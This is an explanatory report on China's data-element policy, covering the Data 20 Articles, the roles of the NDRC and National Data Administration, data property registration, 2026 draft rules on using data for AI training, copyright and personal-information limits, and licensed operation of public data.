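# China's data-element policy: the National Development and Reform Commission, the "Data 20 Articles" and data for AI developers

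## Data as a factor of production, and who makes the policy

China's data-element policy is a set of Party and government documents that treat data as an economic input and try to bring more of it into use. Economists call land, labour and capital factors of production, the inputs an economy needs to make anything. Chinese policy also counts technology as a factor, and central guidelines added data in 2020. "Data element" is the official term for data in this role. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the policy's founding document, twenty articles on basic systems for data known as the Data 20 Articles. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, led the drafting. Since late 2023 a newer agency under it, the National Data Administration (NDA), has done most of the work of turning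 the articles into rules and programmes. The policy matters to Chinese AI developers because the documents bear on who may supply them with training data and on what terms.

### How data differs from land and labour

Many users can share the same data at once, whereas a field carries one crop at a time and a worker on one shift cannot work another. In *构建数据基础制度 更好发挥数据要素作用*, an interview for the state news agency Xinhua (潘, 2022), an NDRC official said that data is intangible, that use does not consume it, and that people can copy it endlessly at close to zero cost. A hospital could give the same archive of scans to ten AI companies and still have all of it. Each extra user benefits from the data and costs almost nothing to serve, which is the economic case for letting data circulate.

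The same properties make data hard to sell. A seller cannot take back a copy, and a buyer can pass it on. The cost of making another copy is no guide to the price. The official listed four problems in data trading: establishing rights, setting prices, getting the parties to trust each other, and supervising them. A company that expects to lose control of its data by sharing it will probably not share it, so much of the policy aims to give data holders enough control, and enough of the income, that they let others use their data.

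According to the official, the drafters got around the ownership problem by playing down ownership and stressing use. English summaries sometimes miss this. *Data market + Foreign talent + Bio-based materials*, a briefing from MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, lists a right "to own data" among those in the articles, but the Chinese term means a right to hold data. A company can hold and use data even if its ownership is unsettled.

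### The four systems

The articles divide into four systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2023).

The first concerns property rights. It splits rights in data into a right to hold, a right to use and a right to operate (to supply data products to others), and calls for separate arrangements for public, enterprise and personal data.

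Under the provisions on circulation and trading, holders may trade data through exchanges or directly with one another. The state limits the number of exchanges and separates their functions from those of data vendors. The government guides the price of public data used for digital development, while the market sets prices for enterprise and personal data.

Under the income distribution system, returns go to those who invest and contribute, for example through dividends or commissions. The government then adjusts this distribution, taking into account disadvantaged groups and companies that might use data to build monopolies.

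Security governance, the last of the four, covers security and algorithm reviews and a "negative checklist" of data whose trade is banned or strictly limited. Companies can enter the market easily but face strict supervision afterwards.

Much of the wording in the "Data 20 Articles" is tentative. The document calls for exploring a property-rights system and studying new ways to register rights, and it urges prudence over trade in raw data. That prudence matters particularly to AI companies, because developers training large models often want the underlying text, images or logs and have little use for a finished report or a yes-or-no verification service.

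### The NDRC's part in the articles

In March 2022, months before the articles came out, the NDRC's high-tech department put forward 28 recommendations, and some of their sentences reached the final text almost unchanged. After two opening points on general aims, they cover the same four subjects as the articles, in the same order. *Some Views on Basic Systems for Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the recommendations in Chinese and English.

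The March paper named two rights, to hold and to use data, and the final version added the right to operate. On two other points, the leadership asked for less than the department had proposed. In March the department wanted large state-owned and internet companies to open data "with public attributes" to the trading market. By December the leadership was calling on leading companies and platforms to license data fairly to and from smaller firms. The department had also wanted the income from opening public data to go mainly to public services, but the final articles call only for exploring a reasonable way to share it.

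According to the official 潘 interviewed, the NDRC assembled experts from several disciplines, sent them on field research and took comments from other bodies. Xi Jinping then chaired the meeting of the Party's central reform commission that approved the text. The Central Committee and the State Council issued it under their own names. It is dated 2 December 2022, and Xinhua released it on 19 December.

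The twenty articles assign coordination to the Inter-Ministerial Joint Conference for the Development of the Digital Economy, which must also evaluate progress regularly and adjust the system. None of the articles mentions the NDRC. But the State Council had already approved the conference in July 2022, and the government's announcement, *Inter-ministerial system established for development of digital economy* (2022), describes it as a body of 20 departments led by the NDRC. NDRC leaders convene it, normally for one full meeting a year, and an office inside the NDRC handles routine work. Other members include the internet regulator, the education and science ministries and the securities regulator.

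Zhong Lun's *Highlights in Recent China TMT Law and Practices* (2023), a law firm's digest, reports that under the articles the NDRC will write rules on data ownership and use. No article gives it that task; the NDRC itself made the commitment on the day the articles were released. Xinhua's *China unveils measures to build basic systems for data* (2022) quotes an NDRC official calling the articles "a landmark, overarching, and strategic move". The official told 潘 that the ministry would build a "1+N" system, meaning one founding document and an open-ended number of supporting ones. The official also promised pilots, data infrastructure, a better supply of high-quality data and a clearer separation between exchanges and vendors. Most of the detail for companies has to come from the supporting documents.

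### What moved to the NDA in 2023

Within three months of the release of the Data 20 Articles, the government proposed to hand the work to a new agency. Premier Li Keqiang signed the plan on 5 March 2023, and the State Council sent it to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. *Translation: Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists the duties that were transferred.

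The National Data Administration (NDA), inaugurated on 25 October 2023, took over four responsibilities from the NDRC: planning for the digital economy, the national big data strategy, the layout of digital infrastructure, and the building of basic data systems, which is the subject of the Data 20 Articles. Its other responsibilities came from the Party office that doubles as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. These were the plan for a "Digital China", smart cities, the digitisation of public services, and the sharing of important information resources across departments and industries.

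The NDRC kept authority over the NDA, a national administration under its management. Inside Privacy's *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National Data Bureau* (2023), written by lawyers at Covington & Burling, predicted that the NDA would absorb the NDRC teams already doing this work. The NDA has five internal departments and, as Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China* notes, vice-ministerial rank, which places it half a level below the full ministries whose data it wants shared.

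The State Council's explanation of the plan made it a precondition that existing arrangements for data security and for supervising data in each industry remain broadly stable. Inside Privacy therefore told companies to expect an additional regulator, with data security, cybersecurity and personal information outside the NDA's remit. The CAC remains the central agency for those subjects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises data security in its own sectors. In December 2022 it issued measures for this in 42 articles, covering the grading of data, its handling from collection onwards, and security testing.

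National Data Administration (NDA) documents may encourage a factory to supply its machine logs to an AI company, but the industry ministry's measures still govern how the factory classifies and protects them. If the logs identify workers, the Personal Information Protection Law also applies. The NDA has the strongest interest in getting data to developers, but it has no power to waive either set of duties.

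### Who signs what

Signatures and document numbers give some evidence of how the NDRC and the NDA have divided the work since. The NDRC is still listed first on large plans that need several ministries. It issued the national data infrastructure guidelines of 31 December 2024 together with the NDA and the industry ministry. The timetable in CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) runs from pilots in 2024–2026, through construction in 2027–2028, to a basic national structure by 2029. 国家发展改革委's *关于促进数据产业高质量发展的指导意见* (2024), guiding opinions on the data industry, sets a growth target of more than 15 percent a year to 2029. The NDRC is again the lead issuer, and the document's number begins with 发改, short for "development and reform".

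Follow-up work tends to go out in the NDA's name alone. A 2025 plan on the security of data circulation has an NDRC number, but the August notice asking the provinces for model cases under that plan came from the NDA's general affairs department (国家数据局, 2025). The same department prepared the draft rules on data for AI that were released for public comment on 26 November 2026, according to the Securities Times (证券时报, *国家数据局征求意见：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用*, 2026).

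The public presentation of data policy has also shifted from the NDRC to the NDA. In December 2022, an NDRC official explained the Data 20 Articles to the press. When the leadership issued its opinions on public data in October 2024, Liu Liehong, head of the NDA, presented them, as 央视网's *国家数据局解读《关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见》* (2024) reported.

A document number shows under whose authority a text was issued, but it is weak evidence of who wrote it. NDA staff may well draft plans that go out under the NDRC's number. The NDA plausibly does the drafting and daily management, and relies on the NDRC's rank when it needs other ministries to act.

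### What binds a company or a court

The Data 20 Articles outrank any ministry's rule politically, because the Central Committee signed them and officials who ignore them answer to the Party. But they are not a law, so their legal force does not match their political weight. They recognise a company's right to use data it has acquired under legal provisions or a contract, and the last article calls for research towards legislation. MERICS describes the articles as establishing "legally enforceable and tradeable rights", which is better read as their aim than as the legal position in December 2022. The table ranks the main kinds of document by the effect they can have on a company.

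| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law | Binding; courts apply it |
| Regulation | State Council, or a local people's congress for its own area | Beijing's regulations on the digital economy, in force since January 2023 | Binding within its area; courts apply it where it fits with statute |
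| Departmental rules | A ministry or regulator | The industry ministry's data security measures, which Zhong Lun places in this class | Binding in the ministry's field; courts refer to them |
| Central opinions | Central Committee and State Council | Data 20 Articles | Direct officials and later rule-making; no basis for a lawsuit on their own |
| Guidelines and plans, including trial versions | NDRC, NDA and other agencies | Data infrastructure guidelines of December 2024 | Steer agencies and pilots; reach a company mainly through contracts, approvals or funding |
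| Draft for comment | Usually the agency in charge | The NDA's AI data rules of November 2026 | None until adopted |

A judge can cite a policy document as part of the reasoning in a civil case, provided it is consistent with the law, but must base the judgment on a statute, a regulation or a judicial interpretation. A National Data Administration guideline in favour of data sharing may therefore help a developer show that a contract was reasonable, but it will not make up for missing consent.

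"Trial" and "draft" are easy to confuse in translation. A trial document is in effect while the agency gathers experience with it, as with the industry ministry's data security measures, whose title includes the words "for trial implementation". A draft is not yet in effect, but the final version can follow quickly. The government took comments on its plan for industrial AI datasets from 15 to 22 April 2026 and released the final version on 8 June, according to CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026).

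## Rights to hold, use and supply data, and what they allow in AI training

The Data 20 Articles set out separate rights to hold, use and operate data, and give nobody outright ownership of it. Under article 3, in CSET's translation, officials are to define each party's rights according to where the data came from and how it was generated.

Articles 5 to 7 apply these rights to particular parties. Companies may earn a return on data they lawfully collect in their business, provided it involves neither personal information nor the public interest. A company may handle personal information only as far as the person has authorised, and it may not rely on blanket consent. People and companies whose activity generates data may obtain, copy and transfer it. Those who process the data may use it, earn money from it and license it to others.

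### Three rights in place of one owner

In July 2026 the NDA issued trial guidelines on registering data rights, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, which define the three rights:

- The right to hold covers keeping lawfully obtained data, or having someone else keep it.
- The right to use covers processing, combining and analysing data, either to improve one's own business or to make derived data.
- The right to operate covers supplying data to others, paid or free, for example by transfer or licence, or as security for a loan.

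The rights to hold, use and supply data can each exist without the other two. Several parties can have the same right in the same data, and none of them can exclude the others.

Luan Mingyue, general manager of the Beijing International Big Data Exchange, defended this design in *以全国统一的数据产权登记体系 有效推进数据产权制度落地见效* (2026). Luan argued that traditional property law fits data badly because it assumes a tangible thing under one party's exclusive control. Luan has an interest in the system, since the exchange registers data rights, but the point still holds. The driver, the courier company, the manufacturer and the mapping service all help to produce a delivery van's driving record, so it would be hard to name one owner. It is easier to settle which of them may analyse the record and which may sell it.

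CCTV's *数据也有“身份证”了* (2026), a report on the launch of registration, illustrates the rights with a carmaker. The carmaker has all three rights in the data it lawfully collects on its production schedules and parts purchases. To get a loan, it authorises a bank to assess its credit with the data, which gives the bank the right to use. It also authorises a broker to trade the data, which gives the broker the right to operate. The carmaker keeps all its own rights in both deals. An AI developer that wants the production records could approach the carmaker or the broker, but the bank has no right to pass them on.

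Derived data is an exception to that last point. Under the guidelines, a party with only the right to use data can acquire all three rights in new data it makes from it. To do so, it must substantially change the content, form or structure through expert processing, modelling or the extraction of key information, markedly raise the data's value, and respect the interests of everyone else involved. If the bank turned the carmaker's records into an index of parts shortages, it could probably sell the index, unless its contract gave the carmaker rights in derived data.

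Much of the work on AI datasets falls near this line. Removing duplicate records from a machine log is unlikely to change it substantially. A log in which engineers have marked the cause of every breakdown is much more likely to qualify. The guidelines set no threshold for either the change or the rise in value.

### What a certificate proves

Registration is voluntary. The process has seven steps: application, acceptance, review, publication, handling of objections, storage of the record as evidence, and issue of the registration certificate. The registry has three working days to decide whether to accept an application and normally ten to complete the registration, not counting time spent on missing evidence, publication or objections. Publication lasts five working days. A certificate is usually valid for up to five years, and the holder can apply to renew it in the last six months.

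Reviewers check whether the description is accurate, whether the applicant obtained the data lawfully and whether the rights are clear. To check that purchased data was obtained lawfully, they read the contract. For derived data, they first check whether the applicant had a right to use the original. They check personal information and "important data", the legal category for data that could harm national security or the public interest, against the statutes on each. A registry must refuse data that comes from an unlawful source or whose ownership is still in dispute.

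China's national system for registering data property rights opened on 11 September 2026 with three registries, the data exchanges of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. On the first day they published 56 certificates so that others could object, and according to Luan they issued them on 21 September. The People's Daily reported in *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施* (2026) that the registrations came mainly from information technology, transport, research and health care.

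All three registries also run marketplaces, so they gain when more data is fit for sale. The guidelines bar a registry from registering its own data with itself and make it liable for the accuracy of its results. Provincial data authorities assess each registry every year.

The national system is meant to replace a patchwork of local schemes that register data as a form of intellectual property. In *數據知識產權登記的理論基礎與規範構造* (2026), Zhao Jiayi and Cheng Zhiting found that these schemes differ considerably in design, that it is unclear what an applicant can register, that review methods are inconsistent and that the legal effect of registration is uncertain.

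A certificate mainly saves buyers from having to check a seller's rights to the data. Lin Yuchu, whose company sells multilingual text and speech for AI, told the People's Daily that without authoritative proof of rights, buyers worry about whether the data is lawful. Under the guidelines, firms that provide data-trading services should accept a certificate rather than repeat the review without good reason. Companies can also show the certificate to accountants and lenders, or offer it as evidence in a dispute.

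Registration still serves only as evidence. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) noted that the April draft proposed no new enforcement right, and the July text did not add one. Anyone who disagrees with how a registry handles an objection can sue, or go to arbitration if the parties have agreed to it, and the registry must follow the result.

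The People's Daily report acknowledged that registries still lack detailed standards for reviewing derived data and public data collected by automated programs, although they have common principles. It also said that few reviewers understand both the technology and the law, and that some companies have doubts about the cost and value of registering. The missing standards matter to AI developers because scraped text and processed datasets are two of their main materials.

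### The November 2026 draft rules on data for AI

The guidelines do not mention AI training. The NDA addressed it on 26 November 2026 in draft rules on data for AI, which Xinhua summarised as twelve measures in three parts. The public can comment until 6 December. A Sina News item of 2 December still described the text as a draft, and the NDA has not adopted it as of 5 December.

Under clause 1, whoever has the right to use data may train AI on it and use it in inference, which means running a finished model. Whoever has the right to operate data may supply it to others for either purpose. Both permissions apply only if the activity breaks no law or contract and does not infringe anyone's lawful rights. The carmaker's broker could therefore sell the production data to an AI company but could not train a model on it without acquiring the right to use it. The bank could train on the data only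 if its contract did not limit it to credit assessment.

**Contracts that name no purpose.** Many older data contracts were written without AI training in mind. Under clause 4, if a contract does not state what the data is for, the company that received it may train on it or supply it to others for training, within the law and without infringing anyone's rights. This default favours developers, and a seller who objects would have to write a restriction into the contract. Read alone, clause 4 would even let a buyer who holds only the right to use the data supply it to others, which clause 1 reserves for holders of the right to operate. The two clauses probably have to be read together, but the final text should settle the question.

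**Data from cloud services and smart devices.** Here, by contrast, the default favours the customer. If a factory rents connected machine tools and lets the manufacturer collect their readings, the factory could obtain or copy the readings and use them for AI training, or give them to another developer. The manufacturer would need the factory's explicit authorisation to do the same, and a contract that only allowed collection would not be enough. The clause covers business customers. Where a device records a private individual, personal-information law applies instead.

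A contractor that cleans or labels a client's data has no rights to the raw data, the intermediate files or the result, unless a law or the contract provides otherwise. It may train on them only with the client's explicit authorisation. For example, a labelling company that serves ten hospitals could not pool their scans to train its own model without each hospital's authorisation. The July guidelines already prevent contractors from registering data they process for clients.

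The draft has no clause on text scraped from the web, so whether developers may train on it has to be inferred from the draft and the guidelines together. The guidelines let a company register the rights to hold and use public data that it collected automatically, provided it did not break into a network, disrupt the service, defeat effective technical protections or harm anyone's lawful rights. If the company has the right to use the data, clause 1 of the draft would permit training on it.

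Selling scraped data is harder, because the company can register the right to operate only for a product made from the data, and only if that product does not substantially replace what the original site offers. A developer could train on a crawl of recipe sites but could not sell a copy of the recipes as a rival site. The guidelines do not settle whether a robots.txt file, in which a site asks crawlers to stay away, counts as an effective technical protection. Text on a public web page may also be under copyright.

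Under clause 9, a company that built a model on data later found to have a compliance problem could still have rights in the model. It would first have to bear any liability the law imposes, and keeping the model must not itself break the law. Developers would welcome this, because removing one source from a trained model is difficult and retraining is expensive. The clause does not rule out damages or an order under another statute.

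Clause 9 would also have officials explore treating a registration certificate as an important factor in deciding whether a buyer took reasonable care and whether to reduce their liability. If courts and regulators accepted this, developers would have a strong reason to prefer registered data. The guidelines cap certificates at about five years, and the draft does not address what happens when one lapses after training, though it surely makes sense to judge a buyer's care as of the time of purchase.

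### Copyright and the abandoned fair-use proposal

All of these permissions depend on other laws, mainly the Copyright Law for text, images and music. That law lists the uses that need no permission from the author, and training a commercial model is not among them, so a right to use a dataset does not include a copyright licence for the novels in it.

The NDA proposed a way around this in April 2026. Clause 15 of its draft dataset plan would have had officials "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright" and explore flexible regulation of the training stage. Fair use lets people use protected works without permission or payment. Expanding it would have helped developers of large language models more than anything in the November draft, because they cannot negotiate separately with the copyright holders of billions of web pages.

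The final plan, dated 3 June, dropped the phrase. In the text that Yicai published, clause 15 calls for better rules on using data in training, for the "orderly" use of copyrighted works, and for better arrangements on licensing and revenue sharing. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) presents the change as a sign that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in data for AI.

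The November draft continues in the direction set in June. It contains no fair-use exception, and it encourages AI companies to offer money, other data or access to models in exchange for data. For creators, it suggests free, high-quality AI tools and a long-term way to share the benefits, but it doesn't set a rate or name anyone to collect the money. It also requires AI companies to take reasonable measures against output that infringes copyright, and taking such measures is grounds for reducing their liability.

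The NDA could not have changed the Copyright Law by itself, because only the national legislature can do that. A developer that trains on copyrighted books without a licence is therefore in much the same legal position as before April.

### Personal information, security and the CAC's rules

Clause 12 of the draft requires strict compliance with the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A Shenzhen guide for big-data companies, *深圳市大数据领域行业知识产权保护指引*, lists the usual duties for personal data. Companies must tell people what they collect, get their consent, collect no more than necessary, and use the data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Biometric, financial and location data require explicit consent and strict protection. The purpose limit is the main obstacle to training AI on personal data. For example, the operator of a navigation app that collected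 journey data to give directions would generally need a new legal basis before training a chatbot on it.

Anonymised data falls outside the guide's definition of personal data, and the Data 20 Articles encourage better ways to anonymise. But free text, such as medical notes or customer-service chats, is hard to anonymise without removing much of what makes it useful for training.

Separate duties apply to storing, protecting and exporting important data. The draft also lists abuses to prevent, including data poisoning (planting false examples to corrupt a model), unauthorised caching and unlawful transfers abroad.

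The CAC and six other agencies issued rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using any personal information. A registration certificate may help a provider show that its source was lawful, but it does not bind the CAC, and the November draft would not change that.

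### Should data be property at all?

A contract binds only those who sign it, so if a buyer leaks a dataset and a stranger trains on it, the seller cannot enforce the contract against the stranger. A right enforceable against everyone would close this gap, and supporters also expect it to make companies more willing to sell data. The scholars Xinhua quoted when the guidelines came out were all favourable. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University praised the mix of public institutions and companies allowed to act as registries, and Chang Pengao of Peking University thought the review procedure balanced quality with speed. Their brief comments to the state news agency were more about the design of registration than the need for property rights.

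Academics who have written about the right in more detail disagree about how strong it should be. In *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建* (2025), Zhang Suhua of Wuhan University argued that registration should decide whether a right holds against third parties. Under Zhang's proposal, separate service firms would review the substance of applications, and registries would check only the paperwork unless there were obvious signs of trouble. The NDA instead made registries responsible for the substantive review and did not specify any effect on third parties. Zhao and Cheng would register only collections of a certain size that someone has substantially processed, which would exclude many of the raw records that companies can now register.

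There is also a case against having such rights at all. Companies already protect data with passwords, contracts and trade-secret law, and they produce plenty of it without the incentive of a property right. An AI developer who combines a thousand sources would have to check an additional set of rights for each one. Large platforms have the staff to register everything, and might use certificates to strengthen their control over data that their users produced. The NDA's version weakens this objection because its rights are not exclusive, so a second company that lawfully collects the same facts gets its own rights. But non-exclusive rights also give less of the protection that supporters want. A holder can act against someone who copied its data, but it may not need property rights to do so.

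Chinese courts have mostly protected data through unfair-competition law rather than as property. In 2018, courts in Hangzhou protected a Taobao analytics product against a rival that was giving out access to it. They recognised Taobao's financial interest in the product but declined to declare it Taobao's property. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, expressly forbids a business to use fraud, coercion or circumvention of technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, where this harms the holder and disrupts competition.

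A Beijing case more directly concerned AI training. Datatang, a data company, sued over a collection of Mandarin speech recordings made to train speech-recognition systems, and submitted a certificate from Beijing's local data-IP register. In 2024 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court accepted the certificate as preliminary evidence that Datatang held the data and had collected it lawfully. Datatang won, again under unfair-competition law.

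That is encouraging for holders of the new national certificates, though the Datatang certificate came from a different scheme. Gu Liang, general manager of the Shenzhen Data Exchange, told the People's Daily in October 2026 that the exchange would work to get more courts and banks to accept certificates.

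## Public data: opening, sharing and licensed operation

Chinese policy defines public data as data that Party and government bodies, enterprises and public institutions generate while performing public duties or providing public services. Examples include weather station readings, a city's bus records and state health insurance claims. Water, gas, heating, power and public transport companies may license their data under the same procedures as government bodies, but they don't have to.

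### Three routes out of an agency

**Sharing** moves data from one agency to another. A State Council regulation of June 2025 divides government data into what agencies share unconditionally, share on conditions or withhold. *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (2025), by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院, reports that government service platforms shared data more than 540 billion times in five years. AI developers have no claim to this data, and an agency that received it through sharing can license it onwards only if the agency that supplied it agrees.

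**Open release** puts data on a public portal, where a developer can use it directly. By July 2024, 243 provincial and city governments ran such portals, with 370,320 usable datasets, an average of about 1,500 each.

**Authorised operation** covers data that an agency does not publish. A government body licenses an operator, which turns the data into products and services for the market. An AI developer is normally the operator's customer.

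### "Available but not visible"

Article 4 of the Data 20 Articles sets the terms for supplying public data to society, including that "raw data does not leave the domain" (原始数据不出域). Raw data stays in systems its provider controls, and others can use it without seeing it. For example, a bank might ask whether a loan applicant has paid social insurance for two years and get back a yes or a no. CSET's translation omits the "not" (不) and reads "raw data does leave the domain", which reverses the meaning. Draft rules from Datong and Changzhi, two cities in Shanxi province, repeat the Chinese phrase with the "not" included.

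Following this principle, the article encourages agencies to supply public data as models, verification services and other products. It calls for wider supply, according to use, of data that carries no personal information and does not affect public security. It promotes conditional free use for public governance and public welfare, and suggests exploring charges for industrial use. It also says that raw public data should not go straight to market if no agency has lawfully opened it.

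The central opinions of 2024 and the operating rules of 2025 still control the entry of unopened raw data into the market, but they don't repeat the phrase about raw data staying where it is held. The 2025 rules also require agencies to provide a secure environment for developing the data. Cities that write the phrase into their own rules are therefore being stricter than the later central texts require. Whether a developer can get a file may depend a good deal on which city holds the data.

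### The 2024 opinions

The general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council completed their opinions on public data in September 2024 and published them in October. The goals for 2025 were initial rules, a larger and better supply of public data, visible results in key industries and regions, and a group of companies that specialise in data. By 2030, the rules should be mature and the whole system in place, with public data contributing fully to the economy and to government. None of these goals has a number attached, so it is hard to say whether China met the 2025 goals, although the rules existed by then.

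Under the opinions, agencies should prioritize opening the data people most need, make it machine-readable and accept requests. The opinions support training large models for government services, which gives AI companies a chance to work as contractors. They also allow public institutions that already manage government data to become operators by converting into state-owned companies. This helps explain why local governments own so many operators.

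### Who may operate, for how long and at what price

Three sets of rules followed in January 2025, all in force from 1 March.

The registration measures require agencies to register any public data they license out, and encourage them to register the rest. The registry checks the form of the paperwork within 20 working days, publishes the entry for ten and then issues a code, normally valid for three years. This register is separate from the national register of data property rights. It works more like a catalogue, where a developer can find out that a body of data exists and who runs it.

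Under the trial rules on authorised operation, an operator must be a legal entity with the necessary technical and management skills, sound finances and credit, and adequate security. The agency in charge chooses the operator through open tender, invited tender, negotiation or another competitive procedure. An agreement should last no more than five years. The operator must publish its list of products and report regularly on how it uses the data, while the agency discloses which operators it has licensed, for what and until when.

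Operators may not go beyond the licensed scope or abuse a dominant position. They also may not take part, directly or indirectly, in further development of the products they have delivered. Read literally, this rule would bar an operator that sells a dataset of road images from using it to build a driving model that competes with its customers. This may be the most valuable clause in the rules for AI companies, although it is debatable whether "indirectly" covers sister companies in the same group.

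The pricing notice, issued by the NDRC and the NDA, makes products for public governance and public welfare free. For industrial uses the operator may charge a fee, within limits set in three steps. Development and reform departments, together with data authorities, first cap the operator's total revenue from these products. The licensing body then sets a maximum price for each product, and the operator picks a price at or below it. The revenue cap works like this:

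- maximum revenue = operating cost + permitted profit + tax
- permitted profit = operating cost × (average 10-year government bond yield in the previous year + up to 6 percentage points)

If an operator spends 10 million yuan a year and bonds yield 2 percent, its permitted profit is at most 800,000 yuan. If it earns more than this cap, the authorities deduct the excess when they set the next cap, within about three years. Because permitted profit rises with cost, the operator has little reason to economise, and keeping costs down depends largely on how strictly officials examine its accounts.

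### Weather data, from the agency to an AI company

The China Meteorological Administration combines its own observations with data from nearly 200,000 stations run by other industries. People's Daily reported in October 2026 that the agency had shared more than 100 data products with nearly 1.3 million users. New measures on supplying, circulating and securing weather data took effect on 1 November.

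The operator is the least developed part of the arrangement. An agency official told the financial news service Cailian in June 2026 that authorised operation was under way, along with identity tags that let the agency trace weather data as it changes hands. In late August, however, Economic Information Daily still listed the agency and the departments for education, labour, natural resources and transport as working to put authorised operation into practice.

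Meanwhile, an AI company gained access to the data through a joint project with the agency. In July 2026 the agency released Fenghe, a language model with at least 100 billion parameters that answers questions about weather and risk. The agency's public weather service centre built the model with Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, and a research institute in Xiong'an. China Science Daily reported that the model was trained on 50 million tokens (word fragments) of weather-service text. A general model's first training uses trillions of tokens, so the partners presumably adapted an existing model. The newspaper's report does not mention a licensed operator.

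Outside developers can download Fenghe's full weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or query the model through an interface. The release does not include the training text. A company that wanted to train its own model on the same material would have to use Fenghe's answers instead or negotiate with the agency.

### What each form of access is good for

Local rules differ on what an operator may deliver. Chongqing's November 2024 draft lists de-identified datasets alongside models, software components, interfaces, services and reports. Gansu's December 2024 draft lists models, interfaces, services and reports, but not datasets.

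The difference matters because developers use data at three stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a huge body of text or images. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a task with a smaller, more carefully chosen set. In retrieval, a finished model looks up data as it answers. The table shows roughly what each form of delivery allows, if the contract permits it.

| What the developer receives | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
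|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Yes, if there is enough data | Yes | Yes, from a stored copy |
| Access inside a secure environment | Seldom practical | Yes, if the developer may take the trained model out | Only inside the environment |
| An interface | No, unless it allows bulk copying | Limited | Yes |
| Reports or yes-or-no results | No | Very little | Single facts only |

Data that is "available but not visible" thus works well for retrieval but poorly for pretraining. A medical AI assistant, for example, could check a drug against an insurance catalogue through an interface. For fine-tuning, a developer can bring its model to the data, but it must then trust the operator with the model, and the operator must make sure the model has not memorised private records.

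Some public data reaches model builders as datasets. A transport ministry official told Economic Information Daily that developers had built an AI agent using data on road network operations. The official said that during the spring travel season the agent judged congestion with over 80 percent accuracy and recognised incidents and weather in video with over 92 percent accuracy, but gave no accuracy figures for the methods it replaced.

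### Earlier evidence from facial recognition

Working for an agency, as Zhipu did, could give companies access to government data long before authorised operation began. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the effects of such work in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They collected information on Chinese facial-recognition companies, their software and their contracts with public security agencies. A company that serves the police may gain access to surveillance video, and the amount depends on the local agency's cameras. The economists therefore used each agency's capacity to collect video as a measure of how much data came with the contract.

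They compared each company's software output before and after it won a contract, and compared contracts rich in data with contracts that offered little. The second comparison matters because any police contract brings money and reputation, which could help a company even without data. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software, meaning products for customers outside government. The economists attribute this to companies' ability to reuse both data and trained algorithms across government and commercial work.

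The study is the best evidence that access to government data can help Chinese AI companies commercially. It is weaker evidence for the present policy, because its companies got close to raw video as police suppliers, and a customer who buys an interface from an operator gets much less access. Face recognition also depends on large numbers of images like those police cameras collect, while a language model's developer may find little of use in most government tables. A gain in software output also doesn't settle whether the people filmed should have had a say.

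### Results by late 2026

Registration has grown quickly. In August 2025, users could find about 11,000 public data resources and 700 products and services on the national platform. A year later, *我国发布第五批50个公共数据“跑起来”示范场景* (高, 2026) reported more than 300,000 registered resources, products and services. The two figures may not cover the same registries, and an entry shows only that data exists, so the increase is weak evidence of greater use.

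By August 2026, 25 provinces had substantive authorised operation of public data. The NDA counted provinces, so the number of individual operators is unclear. On 25 August the agency released 50 demonstration uses of public data, chosen from 731 applications, bringing the total to 150. They include earthquake data for disaster prevention and digitised folk art, and many combine public and company data.

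Sales are harder to trace. Fujian, one of the first provinces to set fees, charges for technical services by the volume of data used, and separately for storage and computing. Its operator delivered the first products under government-guided prices in June 2025, in a contract worth over a million yuan. In December 2025 Chen Ronghui, then a deputy head of the NDA, told People's Daily that authorised operation was still at an early stage. In its May 2026 work plan, the NDA was still urging local governments to set up their pricing systems.

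China National Data Group, a company under direct central control, opened in Xiong'an on 20 October 2026. *China’s National Data Group 国家数据集团* (Stokols, 2026) gives its registered capital as 30 billion yuan. The state-assets regulator holds 20 percent, the three big telecom companies 15 percent each, the two national grid companies 12.5 percent each and a Xiong'an state company the remaining 10 percent. Its shareholders have a great deal of telecom and energy data, but owning shares in the group does not oblige them to hand any over.

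Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) lists the group's tasks as data services, help with managing industry data, and high-quality datasets and text collections for AI. The group is also meant to connect data infrastructure and develop technology. A government adviser told Yicai that the NDA designs the rules and the group handles market operations. At a meeting with the NDA on 18 November, the group was urged to build up its capabilities quickly. It had existed for less than a month, so it is too early to judge what it will supply to AI developers.

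### Objections and official replies

The most common worry is local monopoly. Changzhi's draft would run authorised operation through "one bureau, one centre, one company" and bar other departments from licensing data themselves. Beijing's draft of March 2026 would let departments have outside firms build paid data products only through the official procedure. Huainan, in Anhui province, licenses data for the whole city, although it selects operators openly. Single-channel systems are easier to secure and audit, but a developer who gets poor service has no alternative. In *公共数据资源授权运营的模式选择、权益平衡与风险治理* (2026), Chen Lei and colleagues identify conflicts between wide access and monopoly, and between public benefit and profit.

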